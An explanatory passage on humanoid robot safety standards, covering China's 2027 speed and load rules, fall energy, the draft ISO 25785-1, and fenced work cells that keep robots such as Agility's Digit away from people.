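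China's first national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, and require a humanoid to be able to walk at 1 metre a second or more on flat ground. At the lower speed, a 70-kilogram robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy instead of 35, but takes 20 seconds instead of 10 to cross a ten-metre room. A robot that slows down only near people has to detect them first. Moving slowly all the time removes that need but makes every trip longer.

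Force limits also restrict what a robot can do. According to Beijing Daily, the standards also cover strength, with loads of at least 15 kilograms. Holding up 15 kilograms takes 147 newtons, so a robot with a fixed limit of 100 newtons could not do it. Limits set for an empty hand are also not enough when the robot holds a knife, because the same force on a thin edge produces far more pressure. A robot that walks slowly can still fall hard. The 70-kilogram humanoid in the earlier example released about 550 joules when it fell, about 60 times its kinetic energy at the recommended walking speed.

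### Standards and fences

Existing industrial standards do not cover robots that need power to stay upright. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots and that the standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (25785-1) is meant to fill this gap. In June 2026 it was a committee draft under consultation. According to Novanta's *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would end in mid-2028.

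The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO refers makers of household robots to other standards, such as ISO 13482. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with less work on standards, cybersecurity and social questions.

Until robots can meet such standards among people, makers can narrow the operating domain. Waymo did this when it withdrew from freeways, and factories do it by fencing robots into work cells. A switch on each cell's gate sends one bit, like the door sensor of the two-floor lift. The fence must be strong enough to contain the robot and anything it throws, and the robot must stop whenever the gate opens, before anyone can reach it. People outside are then safe from its movements even if its policy responds to thousands of unlisted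 inputs.

Peggy Johnson of Agility said in ITPro's *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area. Customers had asked to send Agility's humanoid, Digit, to the loading dock to fetch a box and bring it to a workstation. A fenced robot cannot do that job because people work along the route.
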